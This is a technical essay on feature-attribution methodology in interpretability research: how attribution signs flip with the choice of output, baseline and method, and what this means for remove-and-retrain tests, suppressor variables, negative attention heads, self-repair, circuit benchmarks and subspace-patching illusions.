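Researchers who measure a feature's effect by removing it can get opposite signs for the same feature, depending on which output they record and what they replace the feature with. The direction claim requires a score to have the same sign as the feature's effect, so it assumes that the effect has only one sign.

### Logit or probability

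A classifier computes one logit oₖ for each class k, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

p_y = exp(o_y) / Σₖ exp(oₖ)

The probability of a class depends on the logits of all the classes. Suppose a model with three classes has logits of (4, 0, 0) without a feature and (5, 3, 0) with it. The feature raises the first logit by 1 but lowers the probability of the first class from about 0.965 to 0.876, because it also raises the second logit by 3.

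Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. If ξₖ is the feature's effect on the logit of class k, the definition is

1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξₖ)], averaged over the classes k other than y

The first inequality means that the feature raises the class's own logit. The average in the second inequality weights each rival class by its share of the remaining probability when the feature is absent. Cai and colleagues prove that a feature meeting both conditions lowers the class's probability. Adding the feature multiplies exp(o_y) by exp(ξ_y) and multiplies the sum of the rival classes' exponentiated logits by the weighted average. The class's probability falls if the second factor is larger. In the example, the factors are e¹ ≈ 2.7 and (e³ + e⁰)/2 ≈ 10.5.

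The exponentials give extra weight to large increases. If the feature raised the three logits by 1, 1.8 and 0, the first logit would rise by more than the rivals' average of 0.9, but the first class's probability would fall slightly, to about 0.955.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that explanations of logits and of probabilities differ less as the number of classes grows. That may be true of heatmaps in general, but a classifier with a thousand classes can still put most of its remaining probability on one close rival, such as a similar breed of cat. The sign of a feature's effect on the explained class's probability then depends mainly on whether the feature raises the rival's logit more than that of the explained class.

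### Comparing two classes

The same feature also has different signs against different rivals.

| Target output | Without the feature | With the feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.965 | 0.876 | −0.089 |
| Logit of class 1 minus logit of class 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Logit of class 1 minus logit of class 3 | 4 | 5 | +1 |

All four signs are correct, but the sign for the single logit is the least connected to the model's predictions. As *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A second model could subtract 2 from every logit whenever the feature is present, which would give (3, 1, −2) instead of (5, 3, 0). Its predictions would be the same as the first model's, but the feature's score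 for the first logit would be −1 instead of +1.

The paper proposes explaining why the model favours one class over another, since a shift common to both logits then cancels out. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does the same for concepts by scoring the difference between two logits. Explaining the softmax probability also takes the other classes into account, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) finds that this connects the explanation more closely to the actual prediction. With only two classes, the probability always rises with the difference between the logits, so effects on the probability and on the difference have the same sign.

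*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the difference between two logits does not reflect components that affect both equally. For example, a component that raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" by 2 each scores zero, although it may make both names much more likely than any other word.

Some outputs cannot show the direction of a change. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) contrasts the logit difference, which can go up or down when researchers remove part of a model, with the KL divergence, which measures how far the new output distribution is from the original. The KL divergence is never negative, so it gives the size of a change but not whether the right answer became more likely.

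### Changing the baseline

For f(x) = 2x at x = 0.5, the score is f(0.5) − f(0) = +1 with a baseline of 0 and f(0.5) − f(1) = −1 with a baseline of 1. If x is the brightness of a grey pixel and f is the class score, the pixel raises the class score compared with black and lowers it compared with white. The slope is +2 whichever baseline is used, so the sign only shows whether the pixel is brighter or darker than the baseline.

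The choice of baseline can also reverse signs in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline from zero to the mean reversed the signs that Integrated Gradients gave to most features, for the same model and input.

A common response is to average scores over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several such methods, including Expected Gradients, which usually draws its baselines from the training data. Averaging reduces the influence of any single baseline, but the result still depends on where they come from. For f(x) = 2x at x = 0.5, baselines spread evenly between 0 and 1 give an average score of 0, while those spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 give +0.5.

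In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found a baseline that probably gave the wrong sign. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, which served as the baseline, then restored one component's activation from the clean run and measured how much this helped the model answer "Mary".

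When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by adding random noise to its representation, one attention head in the first layer appeared to harm performance. This negative effect disappeared when they replaced the name with "Mary" instead. Earlier research had found that the head helps with the task by signalling that a name is repeated. Its usual attention pattern largely vanished under the noise, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the mechanism they were trying to measure. They recommend swapping names because the corrupted prompt is then still an ordinary sentence.

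### Influential features with a score of zero

Cai and colleagues give the example f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 2(x₁ − x₂) and −2(x₁ − x₂), so both are zero along the straight line from baseline to input, where x₁ equals x₂. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both features a score of 0, although changing either one alone changes the output.

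The Shapley value gives the same result. In the version that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley, absent features take their baseline values. Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its average contribution is 0. Erasure instead gives each feature −1, because setting either one to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

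A different baseline also produces a negative score. With a baseline of (0, 1), only x₁ changes and the output falls from 1 to 0, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 0.

### Remove-and-retrain tests

These ambiguities also affect experiments that compare attribution methods. In an influential test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) rank the pixels of every training and test image by score, replace the highest-scored ones with the average colour, and train a new model from scratch on the altered images. If the scores identify the important pixels, the new model should be less accurate than one trained after removing pixels at random.

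Altered images are unlike the original training data, and retraining the model on them addresses this. One classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a model retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost information.

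The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the scores from noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those scores, did much better. Neither can produce a negative score. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which keeps the signs, did worse than a single estimate.

Other researchers treated similar results as evidence against the methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) concluded that Integrated Gradients was poor at finding important pixels despite its mathematical guarantees. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest did not affect accuracy until 70% were gone. The results could also seem to support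 the non-negativity claim, since the methods without negative scores performed best.

### The Sign issue

Cai and colleagues blame the order of removal. The test deletes the pixels with the highest scores first, so after 90% removal, the images contain only the 10% with the lowest scores. Pixels with strongly negative scores can be very informative, because evidence against one class is often evidence for another. In one image of a handwritten 7, the negative pixels formed a 1, and in an image of a 9 they formed a 4. A retrained model can learn from the remaining pixels, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution method looks bad. Cai and colleagues call this the Sign issue.

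Removal can make the remaining features more informative. Suppose there are 100 images in each of three classes, and a certain shape appears in 60 images of class A, 90 of class B and none of class C. The shape scores positively for B and negatively for A, so the test deletes it from the B images and leaves it in the A images. This raises the share of images with the shape that belong to class A from 40% to 100%. The mutual information between the shape and class A, which measures how much the shape reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to A, rises from about 0.01 to 0.40 bits.

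This increase does not always happen, although Cai and colleagues present it as a theorem. If the shape appears in 5 images of class A and all 100 of class B, its presence is strong evidence against A. Deleting it from the B images removes that evidence, and the mutual information falls from about 0.17 to 0.03 bits. The proof does not cover such cases because it uses an approximation that is accurate only when removal affects a small share of the images. The Sign issue is therefore possible, but only experiments can show how much it distorts the test.

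### Keeping the highest-scored features

Cai and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to remove features in order of absolute score, so that strongly negative features also go early. The other is to keep the highest-scored features, delete the rest and retrain, in which case higher accuracy is better. They compared removing and keeping on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (both small photographs), using a different image classifier for each. The table gives the retrained models' accuracy, in percent, with only 10% of the pixels left.

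| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, highest removed | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, highest kept | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, highest removed | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, highest kept | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10, highest removed | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10, highest kept | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

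In the removal test, every method looked worse than random, although the gap for Integrated Gradients on STL10 was within the noise. When the researchers instead kept the highest-scored pixels, every method beat random and Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets, though its lead on CIFAR-10 was also within the noise.

Comparing the two tests checks the signs. Both leave the same number of pixels, so if positive scores mark support for the class, the highest-scored pixels should be more useful than the lowest-scored ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that the opposite result indicates that the signs are wrong. Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets, while the gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. The failures of these two methods may not be errors, because their signs show a pixel's local effect rather than its contribution.

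Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping features instead of removing them, and found that this barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones. They argue that squared scores avoid the Sign issue, so the removal test seemed to separate the methods better than it did. This is plausible, but SmoothGrad-Squared could also do better because squaring before averaging stops the scores of noisy copies from cancelling out.

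The evidence for ranking by absolute score is mixed. In these tests, the researchers retrained only the classification head, the model's final layer. On MNIST, removing the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute Integrated Gradients scores reduced accuracy to 11.35%, the accuracy of a model that always answers "1". On STL10, accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 15.3% for random removal. On CIFAR-10, it was 19.7%, compared with 19.1% for random removal, so ranking by absolute score did no better than random at 90% removal.

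These figures do not isolate the effect of the sign, because the researchers changed both the order of removal and the amount of retraining. A better experiment would use the same scores and full retraining, and change only whether the ranking uses signed or absolute values. Cai and colleagues report such a comparison only beside one example image, where accuracy was 6% lower after removal by absolute score than after random removal.

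Other factors can distort retraining tests. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained model extra clues. If the deleted pixels trace the outline of a 7, the model can recognize the digit from the gap. Tests that keep pixels instead of deleting them have the same problem, which may have helped Integrated Gradients reach 99.0% on MNIST. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the results also depend on the structure of the data and the smoothness of the heatmap. The sign issue is therefore a good explanation for some of the poor results, but probably not all.

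### The failure on SwinT

Cai and colleagues then tested six methods on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and SwinT, a transformer. To save computation, they retrained only the classification head, on 10% of the training images. They summarized each method by the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-scored pixels and one for removing those with the largest absolute scores. Cai and colleagues report these areas, where higher is better:

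| Method | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

On SwinT, Integrated Gradients did little better than random. Keeping its top 10% of pixels gave 9.9% accuracy, compared with 8.0% for random pixels and 42.9% for Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds noise to the points along the line from baseline to input.

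This failure weakens one of Cai and colleagues' arguments for the new tests. They expected Integrated Gradients to do best because it has the strongest theoretical basis, and they treated its success on the small datasets as a sign that keeping features was the better test. When it did not do best on SwinT, they concluded that the method was at fault. Their expectation therefore can't be used to decide which test is right. Integrated Gradients may also have had an advantage in the small experiments, because its baseline was also the value that replaced the deleted pixels. This is similar to the circularity that Ju and colleagues found in removal tests.

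They suggest two causes for the failure. The output may be flat along much of the line, so that most of the slopes in the average are close to zero, which fits the similar result for gradient × input. Features may also cancel each other, as in (x₁ − x₂)². They argue that the noise in Smoothed Integrated Gradients solves this by exploring other paths, but it would not help in their example. The slopes there are ±2(x₁ − x₂), so noise that averages zero changes them by amounts that also average zero. With a limited number of samples, the two features would get small scores with opposite signs, and which feature got the positive score would be random.

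The baseline may also matter. Expected Gradients differs from Integrated Gradients mainly in averaging over many baselines, which raised the result on SwinT from 3.31 to 15.59 but made almost no difference on ResNet-50.

### Whether stating the choices is enough

Sarpong and Commey hold that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state which baseline they used, or claim that their scores are the only correct ones. Their checklist asks researchers to state the exact output, the baseline, and whether a heatmap shows signed or absolute scores. On this view, the grey pixel's scores of +1 and −1 don't contradict each other, because they are measured against different baselines.

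This is a good answer to the claim that signs are meaningless, but it leaves open which baseline the user should choose. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) argues that the application must determine the baseline. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant who earns 50,000 dollars, when the average applicant earns 40,000 and the average approved applicant 60,000. If a higher income always helps, her income has a positive score against the first baseline and a negative score against the second. Only the second score helps explain why she did worse than approved applicants.

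The sign can also depend on the attribution method. For the earlier function x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₁x₂, Integrated Gradients and erasure gave opposite signs with the same output and baseline, so researchers have to state the method too. A clearly stated baseline can still be a poor one, like the noise in Zhang and Nanda's experiment.

For comparisons between studies, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. Researchers should then compare the baselines and how each method treats absent features, and estimate each method's numerical error. They should report that the methods disagree only if all of these match.

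By this standard, some apparent sign errors occur only because the method explains one output and the test measures another. The violation test of Liu and colleagues measures the model's confidence in its prediction. A method that explains the logit instead is correct to give the feature in the three-class example a score of +1. But removing the feature raises the model's confidence from 0.876 to 0.965, so the test records a violation. A high violation ratio could therefore result from wrong signs or from this mismatch. Researchers could tell these apart by running the test twice, once with the probability and once with the output that the method explains.

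## Whether use and a positive score can come apart

Even when researchers have fixed the output, baseline and method, a score with the right sign can mislead someone who wants to know what the model uses. The use claim, which holds that a positive score shows that the model uses the feature, can fail. Readers also often take a score of zero or below to mean that the model does not rely on the feature, and this inference can fail too.

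### A feature that only cancels noise

The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ outputs 1 at the input (3, 2). Because the model is linear, all of the earlier methods give x₁ a score of +3 and x₂ a score of −2 with a baseline of (0, 0). A heatmap would show x₂ as evidence against the output.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) explain why a good model might subtract one feature from another, using an example that goes back to Haufe and colleagues (2014). One sensor is meant to record a signal z, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, but it also picks up a disturbance η, so its reading is x₁ = z + η. A second sensor records only the disturbance, so its reading is x₂ = η. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives z exactly. The second reading is a suppressor variable because it is independent of the class, but the model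 needs it to remove the disturbance from the first.

Suppose the disturbance is +2 or −2 with equal probability.

| Class z | Disturbance η | Input | Score of x₂ | Output | Output without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | (3, 2) | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| +1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +2 | (1, 2) | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) | +2 | −1 | −3 |

The model does the same subtraction in every row, but the score of x₂ changes sign with the noise and averages zero. Without x₂, the model gets the class wrong in the second and third rows, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The score of −2 at (3, 2) has the correct sign, because removing x₂ raises the output from 1 to 3. But the extra 2 is only noise, so the negative score doesn't show that the model doesn't need x₂.

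We would see the mistake if we removed the feature on many inputs and measured the error instead of a single output. Wilming and colleagues do this calculation for a more general case, where the noise in the two readings is only partly correlated. Setting the weight of x₂ to zero raises the mean squared error by α²c²s₁², where α is the weight of x₁ in the best classifier, c is the correlation and s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in x₁. The increase is positive whenever the noise is correlated at all.

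Wilming and colleagues interpret the example differently. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so they treat any non-zero score for a suppressor as a fault. The gradient fails by this standard, as do tests that delete or shuffle a feature. The "pattern" of Haufe and colleagues, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, passes. In the table, where the output equals z, the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. These scores describe the data correctly, but they would be wrong as a description of the model, which cannot compute its output without x₂.

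In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LRP and several other methods also failed to identify suppressors as unimportant. It notes that the effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor because this changes the model's output, even though the change can have no effect on the real outcome. Neither a positive nor a negative score therefore shows whether a feature carries information about the class or only removes noise from another feature. Checking the feature's association with the class in the data would help distinguish these cases.

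### Attention heads that count against the right answer

Trained language models contain parts that behave in a similar way. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the kind of sentence that Zhang and Nanda later used in their patching experiments. They measured the logit of the correct name (here "Mary") minus the logit of the repeated name ("John"). This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them.

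Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads that act directly on the answer by replacing each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads, which they call name movers. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The same replacement raised the difference for two others, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head). These "negative name movers" also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

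Any method that measures how removing a head affects performance on this task would give the two heads large negative scores. Wang and colleagues still included them in the circuit, which has 26 heads in the paper's first version. They speculated that the two heads lower the model's confidence, which reduces the loss when a prediction is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a more general explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This copy suppression accounted for 80% of a sample of the completions on which the head had its greatest effect. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of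 its effect on the model's predictions remained.

This explains the negative scores in the task with names. The right answer there is a word from earlier in the sentence, so the head suppresses it by the same rule, though not by enough to change the model's first choice. The negative score is correct for the task, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head is a defect or that it plays no part in how the model handles names. Over ordinary text, the head lowers the model's loss (its average prediction error), as measuring the loss on a broad sample with and without the head would show. The choice of output also matters, because lowering the logit of "love" raises the probability of "war" but leaves the logit of "war" unchanged.

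It is less clear why such heads form. McDougall and colleagues consider the hedging explanation, but their evidence is inconsistent. In a figure caption, they describe head 10.7 as reducing the model's overconfidence, but in the text they report that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. If the head reduces overconfidence, removing its direct effect should make the model more overconfident.

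They are firmer about attribution, arguing that methods that look only for the positive components of a task "will not find faithful explanations" of the model's behaviour. This contradicts a rule like NeuroFaith's, which gives credit only for scores above zero.

### When other parts make up for a removed one

A part of the model that clearly helps can also score zero or below if the score comes from removing it, because other parts may compensate. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that start copying the right name only after the usual name-mover heads are knocked out. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

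Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it in several families of models on general text. They first computed a head's direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next word. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in that logit. Self-repair is the difference between the two changes:

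self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. The erasure score is therefore +0.2. It would be zero if the later parts made up 0.5, and negative if they made up more. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount made up varies greatly from word to word, even for the same head, and is sometimes larger than the head's direct effect.

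They trace part of the effect, possibly 30%, to normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final hidden state by a factor S that is proportional to the state's length. A head that helps usually points in the same direction as the rest of the state, so removing it makes the state shorter and the new factor S′ smaller. Dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer whose removal affects nothing else, the change is

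Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15 and removing a head takes away its direct effect of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization alone offsets more than half of the loss. If S/S′ is 1.04, the logit changes by 0.60 − 0.52 = +0.08. Removing the head then raises the logit even though the head had added 0.5 to it, so erasure gives the head a negative score.

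The result also depends on how the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda studied one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of words where its direct effect was greatest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of these words when they replaced the head's output with outputs from unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. For another last-layer head, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

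Copy suppression also causes self-repair. When researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right name's logit by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the task with names to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend more to the name and copy it once the name movers are gone.

An erasure score of zero therefore doesn't show that a head contributed nothing. To check whether it contributed, researchers can compare the score with the direct effect, hold all later parts at their original values while removing the head, or remove the head together with its backups. The direct effect isn't a full substitute for the erasure score, though, because it leaves out the head's effects through later parts.

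### Choosing a circuit by signed or by absolute score

Because of the negative heads, anyone who builds a circuit from attribution scores has to decide whether to rank the parts by signed or absolute score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, note that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want the parts that help the model do a task, while others want every part with a strong effect, helpful or harmful. The benchmark measures the two separately.

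Both measures start from the same ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the logits of two answers, and N is the full model. C is the circuit, with every part of the model outside it set to its activations on a different prompt, and ∅ is the model with every part set to these replacement activations. A value of 1 means that the logit difference in favor of the right answer is the same for the circuit as for the full model, and a value of 2 means that it is twice as large for the circuit.

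The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over circuits of increasing size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues rank edges (connections between parts) by signed score when they compute CPR and by absolute score when they compute CMD.

To see how the rankings differ, suppose four edges contribute +3, +1, +1 and −2 to the logit difference, so the full model's total is 3.

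| Edges kept | f, ranked by signed score | f, ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The signed ranking never gives a lower value of f than the absolute ranking, because it leaves out the negative edge for as long as possible. The signed ranking gives the circuit closer to the model when the circuit has two edges, but the absolute ranking does when it has three.

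The benchmark's results on the task with names suggest that the difference matters in real models. The figures below are for the method that did best overall, which estimates each edge's effect from an average of gradients. The second column is a lower bound calculated from the average of f. If f averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20.

| Model | Average f, signed ranking | Smallest possible distance from 1 | Average distance, absolute ranking | Average distance, random edges |
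|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 3.20 | 2.20 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

In at least three of the four models, circuits built from the highest positive scores resemble the full model less than random circuits do. These circuits prefer the right name much more strongly than the model does, so they poorly represent the strength of its preference. This is the clearest evidence so far against equating positive scores with faithfulness. For arithmetic in Llama-3.1, however, the signed ranking gave an average f of 0.99, so negative edges may matter less there.

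Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that ranking edges by absolute score can select too many negative edges. They fill a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, then choose the rest by absolute score. On validation data, this rule alone brought circuits closer to the model in three of six combinations of model and task. The distance fell from 0.0411 to 0.0221 for GPT-2 small on the names task, but rose from 0.0417 to 0.0548 for Gemma-2 on school science questions.

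On test data, they combined the rule with an optimizer that chooses all the edges at once instead of one by one, and beat the baseline by small margins in four of six cases. These gains are weak evidence for the rule about signs, because in the same four cases, adding the rule to the optimizer had left the validation result unchanged to four decimal places. The optimizer probably produced the gains.

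Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether an edge keeps its sign when they compute the scores from different samples of the same task. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small (on the names task) and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 (on multiple-choice questions) received both positive and negative scores. Filtering out edges without a clear sign raised CPR in all six validation cases. But in four of the six it also increased the circuit's distance from the model, from 0.0254 to 0.2849 for Qwen-2.5 on the names task. Edges with an uncertain sign may be necessary to reproduce what the model does. The filter also removes edges with small but stable scores, which could explain part of the increase in distance.

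*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues suggest that mixing positive edges with strong edges of either sign may have made the circuits of Nikankin and colleagues more stable. The combined method came close to or beat the best baselines in most cases, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the gradient method in the table above. The comparison is imperfect because the baseline figures match those that Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set, not the private one.

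Later researchers can choose the measure that suits their aim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, reports only the distance for its attribution method on Llama-3.1. Signed ranking is better for finding parts that support a behaviour, while absolute ranking is usually better for explaining everything the model does, including what works against the right answer.

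Neither ranking can correct for scores that change when several edges are missing at once. For Qwen-2.5 on the names, measuring each edge's exact effect by removing it alone gave a distance of 0.49, worse than the 0.02 from the gradient estimates. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, and the effects of single removals may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

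### Directions that score above zero by accident

Conversely, a positive score does not show that the model uses a concept. The simplest counterexample is a direction that means nothing. Suppose the output depends on the hidden state h only through a single direction w, so that y = w · h. Subtracting a vector c at strength λ changes the output by −λ(w · c). The output falls whenever c is less than 90 degrees from w, which is true of half of all directions. If researchers replaced the vectors of four named concepts with random ones, on average two of the four would still count as support.

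The size of the effect is more informative than its sign. In a space with 2,500 dimensions, a random vector typically has about one-fiftieth the effect of a vector of the same length that points along w. The random-vector check suggested earlier for NeuroFaith should therefore compare sizes, not signs.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies this kind of control to circuits, comparing each one with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. All 75 of its circuits outperformed every random set they were compared with. This is a useful minimum, but random circuits are easy to outperform. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, random circuits have an average f of about 0.25 to 0.32. Most of that comes from the last step of the average, between a circuit with half the edges and the full model, where f must rise to 1 for any method.

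A second control removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, which should do badly if the circuit is necessary. *Query Circuits* (2025) found this for its circuits, but on two sets of exam questions both the remainders and random circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2, so a score slightly above zero on those questions is what chance produces. Mueller and colleagues point out that it is easy to damage a model's performance without removing every part that matters, so a poor score for the remainder doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

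Concepts that tend to occur together cause a different error. Suppose a model represents "foreign affairs" along the first axis of a two-dimensional space and "armed conflict" along the second, and its output is the coordinate along the second. Many articles on foreign affairs also mention conflict, so a vector that separates these articles from others might be (0.8, 0.6) rather than (1, 0). Subtracting λ times this vector lowers the output by 0.6λ, so "foreign affairs" gets a positive score even though the output doesn't depend on it. An explanation that cites foreign affairs would then get credit for the effect of armed conflict.

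Re-estimating the vector from articles in which the two concepts occur independently would give (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. Researchers who cannot collect such articles could subtract the part of the vector that points along the other concept's vector. This works less well the more similar the two vectors are. If they are nearly identical, almost nothing is left to test, and the score can only apply to the two concepts together.

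A decoder can also find information that no later part of the model uses, which is a weakness of NeuroFaith's test on two-hop questions. The obvious control is to change the information and see whether the answer changes, but this can also give a false positive.

### The subspace-patching illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues describe how patching one direction of a hidden state can change the output even if the model does not use that direction. This requires one part of the direction to be correlated with the concept but disconnected from the output, and another part to be dormant. A dormant part hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if pushed outside its normal range.

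A hidden state might have two entries, (a, b). Entry a is +1 on prompts of one type and −1 on prompts of another, but no later layer uses it. The model adds b to its output, but b is 0 on all these prompts. The model distinguishes the two types of prompt elsewhere, so neither entry affects its answers to these prompts.

A prompt of the second type has state (−1, 0), and a prompt of the first type has state (1, 0). If we replace the second prompt's position along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the first's and leave everything at right angles to the diagonal unchanged, the second prompt's state moves by (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the output rises by 1. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the entry that nothing reads to push the dormant entry to a value it never takes without patching. The experiment therefore only seems to show that the diagonal carries the concept.

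Erasure gives the same false result. Subtracting (1, 1) from (1, 0) at strength λ gives (1 − λ, −λ), so the output falls by λ. This effect has the sign that would indicate support, and it is linear in λ, so it would also pass a test for a linear trend.

A vector can easily acquire such a dormant part. If b is 0 in all the training examples, a probe detects the concept equally well whatever weight it gives b, and ordinary training leaves that weight at its random starting value. The problem is likely to be worse for methods that choose a direction by its effect on the output, since only b affects the output in this example. Makelov and colleagues also show how the illusion extends to subspaces with more dimensions, and they expect large hidden states to contain suitable weakly active directions.

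Patching the whole hidden state exposes the illusion in this example, because it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and the output stays the same. Patching each entry separately also has no effect. A third sign is that the patched state (0, 1) does not resemble any state that the model produces by itself.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They argue that a search for illusions can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with moving the field forward.

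The reply weakens the claim that patching a trained direction generally misleads, but the two-entry example still shows that it can. Whether an entry is dormant also depends on the prompts. If b is 0 on every prompt in one study but varies on other prompts, the model may well use it there, and calling the result an illusion would be too strong. Researchers who call a result an illusion should therefore state the range of prompts they checked.

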